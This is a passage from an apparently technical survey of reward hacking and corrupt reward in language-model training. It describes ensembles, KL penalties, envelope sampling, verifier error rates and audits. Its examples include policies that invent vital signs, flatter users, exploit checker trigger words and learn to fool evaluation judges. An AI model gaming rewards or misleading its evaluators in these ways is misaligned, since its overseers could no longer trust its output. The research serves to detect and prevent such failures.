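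Conservative training at one stage can also make the next stage worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when the model later trained on its own responses. The paper therefore treats the strength of the penalty used in the first stage as a trade-off between initial quality and later damage.

### Trusting scores only where reward models agree

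An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates may score lower with the others, and this disagreement warns that the reward may be wrong. Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward when the models disagree.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining scores:

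- the mean;
- the worst case, which takes the lowest score;
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose five reward models score one response 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all five give a second response a 2. The first response has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2. But the second has the higher worst-case score, 2 to 1, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score (the mean minus 0.5 times the variance), 2 to −2.5.

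The researchers trained five reward models on the same labels from a gold reward model, changing only the random seed. They used best-of-N with N up to 12,500. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. With either pessimistic rule, the gold score didn't fall as N grew, but optimising the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

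Reinforcement learning still overoptimised against the pessimistic scores, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented this without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but in best-of-16, two with different bases gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Combining models with different bases therefore worked better than combining models with a shared base. For Reddit summaries, the largest models' win rates over the starting policy were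 90.0% with different bases, 87.3% with a shared base and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected chatbot answers were lists, so the labels showed no preference for them. After training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and lost most of their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the policy toward outputs on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

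Later work supports this limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Adding judges reduces the first term, but the total approaches ρσ², not zero. In the researchers' tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than about 1.8 independent judges.

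Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge gives flattering responses an extra point. Their scores would be the same whether flattery really makes responses a point better or all the judges are wrong. This is the same difficulty as in the no-free-lunch theorem, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't remove it.

Afrin and Shihab also had judges choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Five judges together chose correctly more often than single judges, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and overrated the chosen answers less. But no rule for combining their scores was measurably better than the plain mean, including taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement. The test was small, and the model writing the answers got only 3% of them right. Optimisation pressure was also much lower than in the experiments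 by Coste and colleagues, which may explain why pessimism helped less.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion with theory. Averaging reward models reduces reward hacking when the models are unbiased, but models fine-tuned from the same base model can share mistakes that averaging does not remove.

Other methods aim to produce a pessimistic score with less computation or on a firmer theoretical basis. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, but also lists methods that need only one model, such as training it to predict a variance along with each score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the adjusted reward from a model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts ideas from curiosity-driven exploration to make best-of-N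 pessimistic with an existing reward model. None of these methods helps when the reward model's score is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

### What restraint costs

In the earlier example with independent, normally distributed errors, true reward kept rising with N, so optimising less would have lowered it. The case for optimising less therefore depends on the highest scores having large or shared errors. Each method of protecting against such errors involves a different trade-off.

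Quantilisation can lose reward because it accepts any state above its threshold, not only the best. In the case where 0.1% of states are corrupt, about half of the 0.06 bound on regret comes from accepting rewards up to 0.03 below the maximum, a loss the agent can suffer even if nothing is corrupt. The other half comes from the remaining chance of choosing a corrupt state. The loss from the threshold can be larger for language models. If the reward model were perfect and true rewards followed the standard normal distribution, choosing from the top 1% would give an average reward of 2.7, while best-of-10,000 would give 3.9. Everitt and colleagues suggest that in the boat race, a quantiliser could give up about 20% of observed reward and choose from a wide range of winning policies.

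A KL penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Under the limit σ√(2K), cutting the KL budget from 8 to 4 nats reduces the largest possible gain from 4σ to 2.8σ, even with a perfect reward model.

Pessimistic scoring penalises a response only where reward models disagree, so it can leave the policy free to make changes that all of them reward. But it can reject an excellent but unusual response. If four models correctly give such a response a 4 and the fifth gives it a 0, both pessimistic rules rank it below a bland response that gets a 2 from every model. Coste and colleagues note that the worst-case rule can reduce performance for this reason. Developers can adjust the penalty in the uncertainty-weighted rule, but they need a measure of true reward to know whether they have set it well.

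### Envelope sampling

In October 2026, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proposed paying with expert labels instead. Envelope sampling looks for the responses that optimisation could make common, and has experts check some of them before the final training run. It works as follows:

1. Train a trial policy against the current reward model or judge.
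2. Draw responses from the trial policy, and keep rarer ones with a higher probability.
3. Ask experts to score a small number of the responses kept.
4. Use their scores to correct the judge.
5. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

Ordinary samples from the starting policy may miss the judge's worst errors, because the responses it overrates can be very rare before training. Let r̃ be the corrected reward. In this report's notation, the regret, including the KL penalty, is at most

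C · Var(r − r̃) / (2β).

The variance measures how wrong the corrected judge still is on responses like those that experts scored. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy that training might produce to its probability of being drawn for scoring. If training could make a response common but the sample almost never includes it, C is very large.

To keep C small, the researchers consider every reward function close to the current judge and the policy that each would produce. They sample each response in proportion to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, which is the "envelope" of the name. In practice, they multiply the response's probability s under the trial policy by

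1 / (s + (1 − s)e^(−a/β)),

where a is the largest amount by which the judge might have underrated that response relative to the others. If a/β is 4 and the trial policy gives two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the envelope samples them about 54% and 46% of the time.

This assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward are both close to the current judge, which the researchers say typically can't be verified. If the judge is wrong by more than they allow for, the envelope may miss responses that matter.

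They tested the method on a model that wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated those with invented vital signs such as pulse or blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and scored eight notes, and another model used these scores to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
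|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after checking ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after checking envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

These are averages over three runs of 128 training steps. Envelope sampling prevented most of the damage but hardly improved quality over the untrained model, although notes became more complete by the original judge's standard.

In a second experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer to each trivia question and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time before being optimised against the judge and 37.7% afterwards. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 envelope samples, but more than 14,000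 ordinary ones.

Scoring ordinary responses from the trial policy may often be enough. This simpler approach also worked in both experiments, because the overrated responses were rare at first and overrated by similar amounts. The extra weighting helped when the errors differed in size. In the clinical experiment, the method kept about 80% of the trial policy's notes, so the envelope samples can't have differed much from ordinary ones.

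Stronger weighting can take a lot of computation. In the trivia experiments, the expected number of draws per accepted response ranged from about 10 to 13 billion, depending on the settings. Developers can instead train a model to produce envelope samples directly, but the researchers have demonstrated this only in small problems where they could list every possible response.

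## What independent evidence can recover

Envelope sampling depends on expert scores, which contain information that the judge's scores do not. Optimising less adds no such information, and neither does collecting more observed rewards in the two mirror-image worlds of the no-free-lunch theorem. We can distinguish such worlds using a second source of evidence if its readings would differ between them.

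### Feedback from outside the situation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so every reading the robot gets of the shower's reward comes from a short-circuited sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. At each step, the agent receives a reading for a randomly chosen state, or a blank if it can't observe that state from where it is. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

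Corruption now depends on the state the agent observes from. A corrupt state can give wrong readings about any state, including itself, while an uncorrupted state gives either a correct reading or no reading at all.

Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. It observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second.

| | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
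|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of readings. The agent knows that at least one state is not corrupt, so the pair must be correct. With ordinary feedback, the agent has one reading per state, and either could be wrong. It can rule out only true rewards of (1, 0), because then both readings would be wrong.

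### When a majority is enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe it from a state that is safe from corruption;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt.

A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. If at least 2q + 1 states provide readings of the same state's reward, at most q readings are wrong, so more than q are right. The right readings all agree because each state has only one true reward, so they form a majority even if all the wrong ones agree too. With q = 2, five observing states are enough because at least three readings are right, but four could produce a tie.

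Once the corruption-aware agent knows the true reward, it can plan as usual, and its regret per step tends to zero. With ordinary feedback, its regret per step could stay close to the maximum. But learning may take a very long time. The agent in the proof moves at random until it has observed every state from every possible position, and the bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with the distance between states.

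In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can observe a state only from that state, so the second condition holds only if q = 0.

The majority vote returns the wrong reward when too many observers share an error, for example when three of the five states have the same fault. The agent sees nothing unusual when this happens. If every state is corrupt in a consistent way, the readings look exactly like those of a world without corruption.

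Everitt and colleagues think a limit on q is natural for faulty sensors, because whether a sensor fails depends on where the agent is, but they suggest that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. A person who overrates flattery, for example, will do so wherever they are asked, so asking in more places doesn't help.

Asking more judges may not help much either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges carried only about two effective votes. If all nine shared an error, the theorem would require at least ten more judges without that error.

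### Learning from what people do

An agent can also learn about rewards by inferring what a person wants from their actions, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can be misled, although some researchers had argued that it was safe from reward corruption because it uses what it observes only as evidence and has no incentive to distort it.

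Their example is abstract, but it works like a powered wheelchair that can drive to the kitchen, drive to the garden, or let its user steer. In the garden, the wheelchair always reads the user's action as an attempt to stay there. There are two possible explanations:

- The user wants to be in the kitchen and steers towards it, which works only half the time. A faulty sensor in the garden misreads the action.
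- The user wants to be in the garden and tries to stay, but the wheelchair rolls into the kitchen half the time. The sensor works.

The two explanations predict the same readings and movements. The kitchen's sensor works but provides no evidence about which place the user prefers, because the user's steering has no effect there. If the wheelchair considers faults unlikely, it will infer that the user prefers the garden and stay there, which is the worst thing it could do if the first explanation is true.

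The wheelchair fails even though it is trying to do what the user wants, because all its evidence comes from one faulty source. Everitt and colleagues note that this example had to be more elaborate than the shower example, so agents that learn from behaviour may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. They expect the safest agents to combine several sources, such as observed behaviour, stories that convey human values, and careful human evaluations made in a safe setting.

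### Using structure instead of more observations

Sometimes an assumption about how rewards are related can replace extra observations. The algorithm that Mancuso and colleagues designed for "spiky" corruption uses the smoothness of the true reward to find corrupt states. It assumes that for any two states x and y,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d is a measure of distance that the designers supply. Every uncorrupted state y then limits the true reward of x to between r(y) − d(x, y) and r(y) + d(x, y).

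In the grid with two false corners, one corner shows an observed reward of 11 when its true reward is 6, while the cells beside it have rewards of 7 and 6. The true reward can change by at most 1 per step, so the 7 implies that the corner is worth at least 6, and the 6 implies that it is worth at most 7. The neighbouring cells thus give the agent evidence from outside the corner, although they provide no direct reading of its reward.

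After flagging a state, the algorithm replaces the observed reward with the lower limit, here 6. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this leads to a best policy if at least one best policy avoids all the corrupt states. That policy keeps its full reward, and no other policy can appear better than it is, because the lower limit never exceeds the true reward. In a second grid, corrupt cells lay on the way to the goal, so the proof didn't apply. The agent still learned the best route, but needed about twice as many episodes as one that saw the true reward.

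The limits could also show where direct evidence would be most useful. Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking a supervisor about the state where learning the true reward would most reduce the possible regret, but they did not test this.

A suitable distance is hard to find for language models. One wrong sign can make a correct proof incorrect while leaving the text almost identical. The limits would have to allow the true reward to jump from 1 to 0 between such close neighbours, so they would rule out very little.

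### Automatic checkers and their error rates

Researchers can measure the errors of an automatic checker, or verifier, by comparing its verdicts with those of a more thorough check. Suppose a correct response deserves a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The checker can make two kinds of error:

- a false positive, which rewards an incorrect response, with probability ρ⁺;
- a false negative, which rejects a correct response, with probability ρ⁻.

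If these probabilities don't depend on anything else about the response, correct responses get an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and incorrect ones get ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, correct responses average 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the factor that describes random flips of preference labels. CleanRM divides by the same kind of quantity, which it estimates from trusted labels.

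J also scales the training signal. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training with checkers, draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If half the responses are correct, a perfect checker gives them rewards 0.5 above the average and gives the others rewards 0.5 below. With the imperfect checker, the average reward is 0.45, and correct responses are on average 0.35 above it and incorrect ones 0.35 below, which is 0.7 times the difference with a perfect checker. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the training signal but not its direction.

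Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to predict how training will go. If p is the probability of an incorrect response, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, p changes over time at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

J is the only one of these quantities that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. Errors disappear in the long run if J is positive and take over if it is negative, while at J = 0 there is no systematic change. As long as J stays positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. The formula also implies that a policy that never produces a correct response (p = 1) can't learn, even from a perfect checker.

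Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while adding errors to the rewards. Its performance on new problems improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

### How much error training tolerates

Some models learn well even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which corresponds to a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when it trained on correct rewards.

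However, J does not fully predict how training turns out. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was 0.4. Noise can also lower the final result when training stops after a fixed time or includes a KL penalty. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the final score was 20.8 without added errors. With a J of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

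A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a checker is accurate, because training with a checker whose J is 0 can also raise the score. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems.

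False positives that the policy can learn to trigger are the greatest danger. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, a checker that rewarded any response containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

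A single measurement of J can miss this danger. Suppose 1% of incorrect responses contain the trigger before training and the checker makes no other mistakes, so J is 0.99. If the policy learns to put the trigger in every incorrect response, ρ⁺ rises to 1 and J falls to 0, even though the checker hasn't changed.

A checker's error rates can also change because the responses become harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers. Its false-positive rate, the share of incorrect responses it accepted, was 32% for a weak model and 83% for a stronger one.

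### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with a fixed checker that accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones. Let a be the share of responses that the checker accepts, which is also the average reward, and let w be the share of accepted responses that are incorrect. The share of all responses that are correct is then a(1 − w).

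Training always increases a in their idealised model, but w can rise too. Correctness falls when

a × (increase in w) > (1 − w) × (increase in a)

over a very short period. Suppose the checker accepts 70% of responses and 30% of those are wrong. If acceptance rises by one percentage point and the mix stays the same, correctness rises by 0.7 points. If w rises by more than one point in the same period, correctness falls.

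The proportions of correct responses and accepted errors can change even though the checker gives both the same reward. Common responses affect the policy's parameters more than rare ones, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves as they spread. The outcome also depends on whether parameter changes that raise the probability of correct responses relative to rejected ones raise the probability of accepted errors even more.

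Moya and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulation in which the checker accepted two thirds of responses at the start. Correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted responses were initially wrong. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the start when half were.

The data from training cannot in general reveal which accepted responses are incorrect. However the accepted responses divide into correct and incorrect ones, swapping the two groups would leave the checker accepting the same responses, so training would produce the same rewards and the same policy. A monitor that uses only these data must give the same verdict on a response in both cases, and must be wrong in one of them. Any change to training that suppresses errors in one case suppresses correct responses in the other. This is the mirror-image argument, limited to responses that the checker accepts.

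A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it controls how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards errors. The theorem rules out only a general guarantee, so knowledge from outside the training record can still help. For example, a developer who knows that a program shouldn't contain hard-coded test answers can look for them and may catch many errors.

### Audits and selective control

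Moya and colleagues use audits to determine whether an accepted response is really correct. They aim for selective control, which means making accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely.

Training normally moves the policy's parameters along the reward gradient, g, the direction in which reward rises fastest. Let h be the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Simply moving against h could also suppress correct responses, because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore remove the part of h that points along g, and add the correction

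−λ(h − (g·h / |g|²) g),

where λ sets its strength. This correction is at right angles to g, so for a very small step it doesn't change the total probability of acceptance. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct responses. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of ordinary training on errors, the policy produces fewer errors and more correct responses.

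Auditors can estimate h without checking every response. If they check a random quarter of the accepted responses and count each error they find four times, the estimate will be correct on average.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only for that pair, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The table shows averages over five runs on new prompts.

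| Training method | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Full correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Full correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction against h only, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction against h only, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The audits made a large difference. Removing the part of h along g sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With every accepted response audited, the full correction reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction.

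This task was well suited to auditing. It had one obvious shortcut, which the model used often from the start, so even a few audits would find it. Real checkers may have many different weaknesses, some of which a model starts to exploit only late in training.

### What audits cost and what happens when auditors err

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses required an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Each audit in this task only compared two strings of digits, but an expert might need an hour to check a long proof or a complicated program. At that rate, 72 audits would take about two weeks of full-time work.

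Rare errors take more audits to find. If one accepted response in a thousand is wrong, 72 random audits have only a 7% chance of finding any error. Envelope sampling can find such errors with fewer checks. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

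Repairing the checker can be cheaper than auditing its verdicts throughout training. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Using a perfect checker only occasionally may not be enough. In the arithmetic experiments with triggers, preventing collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

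Moya and colleagues used audits that were always right, but a short calculation extends their method to auditors who make random mistakes. Suppose an auditor marks a correct response as wrong with probability α and misses an accepted error with probability β. Since g is the sum of the gradients for correct responses and accepted errors, the gradient for correct responses is g − h. The auditor's average estimate of h is therefore

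(1 − β)h + α(g − h) = (1 − α − β)h + αg.

The full correction removes the αg term, which would otherwise also push against reward and could suppress correct responses. This leaves the right correction multiplied by 1 − α − β, the same factor as J. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the correction keeps 70% of its strength on average.

Auditors' mistakes are more serious when they depend on the content of a response. If auditors always miss a certain kind of error, the correction does nothing specifically to reduce it, and training can continue to reinforce it. If they reject an unusual but correct method, the correction suppresses that method. The policy may even learn to mislead the auditors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reasoned before answering learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

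An auditor therefore needs to catch mistakes that the checker misses. In the digit task, an auditor who also looked only at the last pair would approve every copied hint, so the correction would be zero.

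## Where tolerance of wrong labels and protection from corrupt reward meet and part

Expert audits are slow and expensive, while many noise-tolerant methods need only a different loss. It would be convenient if those methods were enough. The case for relying on them has three premises:

1. Reward models are corrupt because some of their labels are wrong.
2. The wrong labels follow the pattern that a noise-tolerant method assumes.
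3. A reward model that is right about its data is safe to optimise.

If all three held, noise-tolerant training would prevent corrupt reward. Each has real evidence behind it, and each fails in some cases.

### Are wrong labels the cause?

The best evidence comes from experiments that vary label noise and optimisation pressure together. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulates human raters with language models. The researchers flipped 0, 17.5, 25 or 35% of the simulated labels at random, trained a reward model on each version and used it for best-of-N sampling. Overoptimisation appeared at 25% and 35% but not at the lower rates, and it generally grew with the flip rate. Without added flips, disagreement among the 13 simulated raters did not cause overoptimisation.

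Labels from real people also led to overoptimisation, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent labelling was partly the cause. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time. The figure was 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt, whose labels led to no overoptimisation in the same tests.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also supports the premise. Preference strength measures how clearly the response labelled as better beats the other. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model significantly worse on test data, while reversing the labels on those pairs improved it.

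Random flips cause overoptimisation because real datasets are limited. With unlimited data, they would mostly shrink the reward gaps. By the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², a dataset with 25% flips is about as informative as a correctly labelled one a quarter of its size when responses are close in quality. The experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* fit this account, since reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and also with fewer labels.

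If label noise works like a shortage of data, correct labels can't rule out overoptimisation, because there can be too few of them. In the same experiments, Coste and colleagues found that best-of-N still overoptimised against some of their five reward models when the labels were correct. The effect was hard to see in the average, even at N = 12,500, so they flipped some labels to make it visible. Cleaner labels delayed overoptimisation in most of the range the researchers could test, but did not remove its cause.

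The theory by Aouad and colleagues suggests that this delay should matter most, and cleaner labels should help most, when data are scarce. They prove that a suitable dataset can bring true reward close to their upper limit, even with noisy labels. In the proof, they compare every pair of about √(2M) responses once and rank each response by its share of wins. Each share averages many labels, so the reward lost to Bradley–Terry noise shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The KL budget they recommend, about log(pM), depends on the number of comparisons and not on the noise.

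In their experiments, the theory fitted slightly less well when the labels were noisy. The researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

Label noise and reward model extrapolation may also need separate remedies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes BSPO, a method that discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. When 15% of the labels were flipped, BSPO still reduced overoptimisation and did better than the other methods tested, but the flips lowered the gold reward of every method, including BSPO.

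Cleaner labels seem to delay overoptimisation when the errors are random. These experiments don't test errors that are all biased in the same direction. Most of them also use a gold model to define the true reward, so any label that hasn't been flipped is correct by definition.

One comparison in *AlpacaFarm* did use human judges. Before reinforcement learning, the policy beat a reference model 44% of the time. It won 43% of the time after training on the noisy simulated labels, 50% after training on the consistent GPT-4 labels, and 55% after training on human labels, even though the human labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's. Consistency helped, but whose preferences the labels recorded mattered more.

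### Do the errors follow the assumed pattern?

Random label flips are a reasonable model of misclicks and lapses of attention. They also made the simulator behave more like real raters. Its ranking of training methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human labels, and simulated and human labels both produced overoptimisation.

But a similar curve doesn't show that people's errors are random. The human raters in the same project chose the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. Longer answers may often be better, but the researchers list the preference for length among the raters' apparent biases. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length of the policy's responses.

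Error rates also differ between pairs of responses. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response changes it to 2 PM, so raters will rarely pick the wrong response. They may reasonably disagree when one response offers practical help and the other offers reassurance.

Noise-tolerant methods can allow for such differences, but they need some way to learn them. The labels alone can't always provide it.

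### The same labels from opposite rewards

Suppose response a is better than response b by a reward gap of Δ, and each label flips with probability ε. The probability that the recorded label favours a is

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ).

Now reverse the true reward, so that a is worse than b by Δ, and change the flip rate to 1 − ε. The probability becomes

[1 − (1 − ε)]σ(−Δ) + (1 − ε)σ(Δ) = εσ(−Δ) + (1 − ε)σ(Δ),

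which is the same as before. This holds for every pair, so no number of labels can distinguish reward r with a flip rate of 0.2 from reward −r with a flip rate of 0.8.

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward uses the same construction. Its mirror world replaces r with 1 − r. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons, so 1 − r and −r produce the same labels. A learner that chooses the best response in one world chooses the worst in the other.

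Assuming that ε is below one half rules out one of the two worlds. In the theory of corrupt reward, a limit on the number of corrupt states serves the same purpose. With decoupled feedback, for example, the limit ensures that most readings of a state's reward are correct. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar limit to labels. An adversary sees each correct label and can flip at most C labels in total, and the learner knows C. The learner gets only one label each time it acts, so it can't ask for more labels on the same attempt and take the majority.

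If random flips affect fewer than half the labels, enough labels on a pair will show which response raters prefer. Assuming a limit on corrupt states guarantees much less under ordinary feedback, because every reading of a corrupt state has the same error.

The assumption about labels is also much less informative when error rates vary. CleanRM requires the probability of rejecting a good response, μ, and the probability of accepting a bad one, ν, to add up to less than 1. Suppose raters mark a response as good 60% of the time. It could be a good response with μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.1, or a bad one with μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.6. Both explanations satisfy the requirement and predict the same labels. Pan and colleagues note that such rates are generally impossible to identify from noisy labels alone, so their method also uses trusted labels.

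### Is a reward model that fits its data safe to optimise?

A reward model trained on wrong labels can be safe to optimize if the policy stays close to the responses that the labels cover, or if developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, as Wolf and colleagues did. The ideal reward model in the theory by Aouad and colleagues is safe even without retraining.

A real reward model has to generalise to unfamiliar cases, and a good fit to its training data does not guarantee that it will do so correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares rewards learned with and without labelling errors. It measures their distance from the true reward using EPIC, which ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. The reward learned from faulty labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned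 from correct labels on the kind of behaviour used for reward learning, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced. A developer who tested the two rewards only on familiar behaviour would therefore have chosen the one learned from faulty labels.

When the labels in that study were noisy, adding more appeared to make the results worse, whereas more labels should help if the errors simply averaged out.

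Tests on held-out comparisons can mislead in the same way. Of the five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on correct labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, but a developer who chose by validation loss would have rejected a reward model that was safer to optimise.

### One example with three kinds of error

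Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting policy corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees the other 20%. By the designers' standard, a correction should beat agreement in 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39.

If 20% of the labels flip at random, the correct response wins

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of recorded comparisons. A method such as rDPO, set to the right flip rate, recovers the original preference:

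(0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 80%.

Now suppose the raters share a bias towards agreement. Half the labels that should favour the correct response favour the agreeing one instead, and there are no other errors. The correct response wins only 40% of comparisons. If the developers still assume random flips at a rate of 20%, they get

(0.40 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 33%,

which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 40%. The method multiplies the observed rate's distance from one half by 1/(1 − 2ε), or about 1.67 here, so it strengthens the majority whether the majority is right or wrong.

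Optimisation then enlarges the difference. With β = 0.2, training on the uncorrected preference would raise the share of agreeing responses from 20% to 65%, and training on the "corrected" one would raise it to 89%.

A better model of the errors could correct the bias in this case, but it would need information that the raters' labels don't contain. If experts found that half the labels that should favour the correct response were wrong, and that all the other labels were right, the kind of conversion CleanRM uses would give 0.40/(1 − 0.5), or 80%.

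Finally, suppose the wrong labels are random flips again and the developers have corrected them all. A third kind of response supports the user's false belief with an invented quotation from an expert. The starting policy produces one once in a million responses, and none appears in the comparisons. The reward model happens to score it 4 points above the correct response. With β = 0.2, training would make it about 600 times as common as the correct response.

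Correcting the labels doesn't address this error, because no term in the loss concerns invented quotations. The corrections could change the score for invented quotations only indirectly, through parameters that the reward model also uses for other responses.

Correction could even make the exploit appear sooner. Random flips shrank the gap between the correct and agreeing responses to 0.75, and correction restores it to 1.39. If the exploit's advantage grows in the same proportion, leaving β unchanged has nearly the same effect as halving it. Developers who switch to a noise-tolerant loss may therefore also need to adjust the KL penalty.

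### Matching defences to errors

The table compares how the main defences cope with five kinds of error.

| Defence | Random flips | Rare outliers | Shared bias | Errors outside the data | Tampered channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for an assumed flip rate | Yes, if the rate is about right | No, it gives them extra weight | No, it can strengthen the bias | No | No |
| Capping or dropping labels that don't fit | Partly | Yes, if similar labels are mostly right | No, it may drop the correct labels | No | No |
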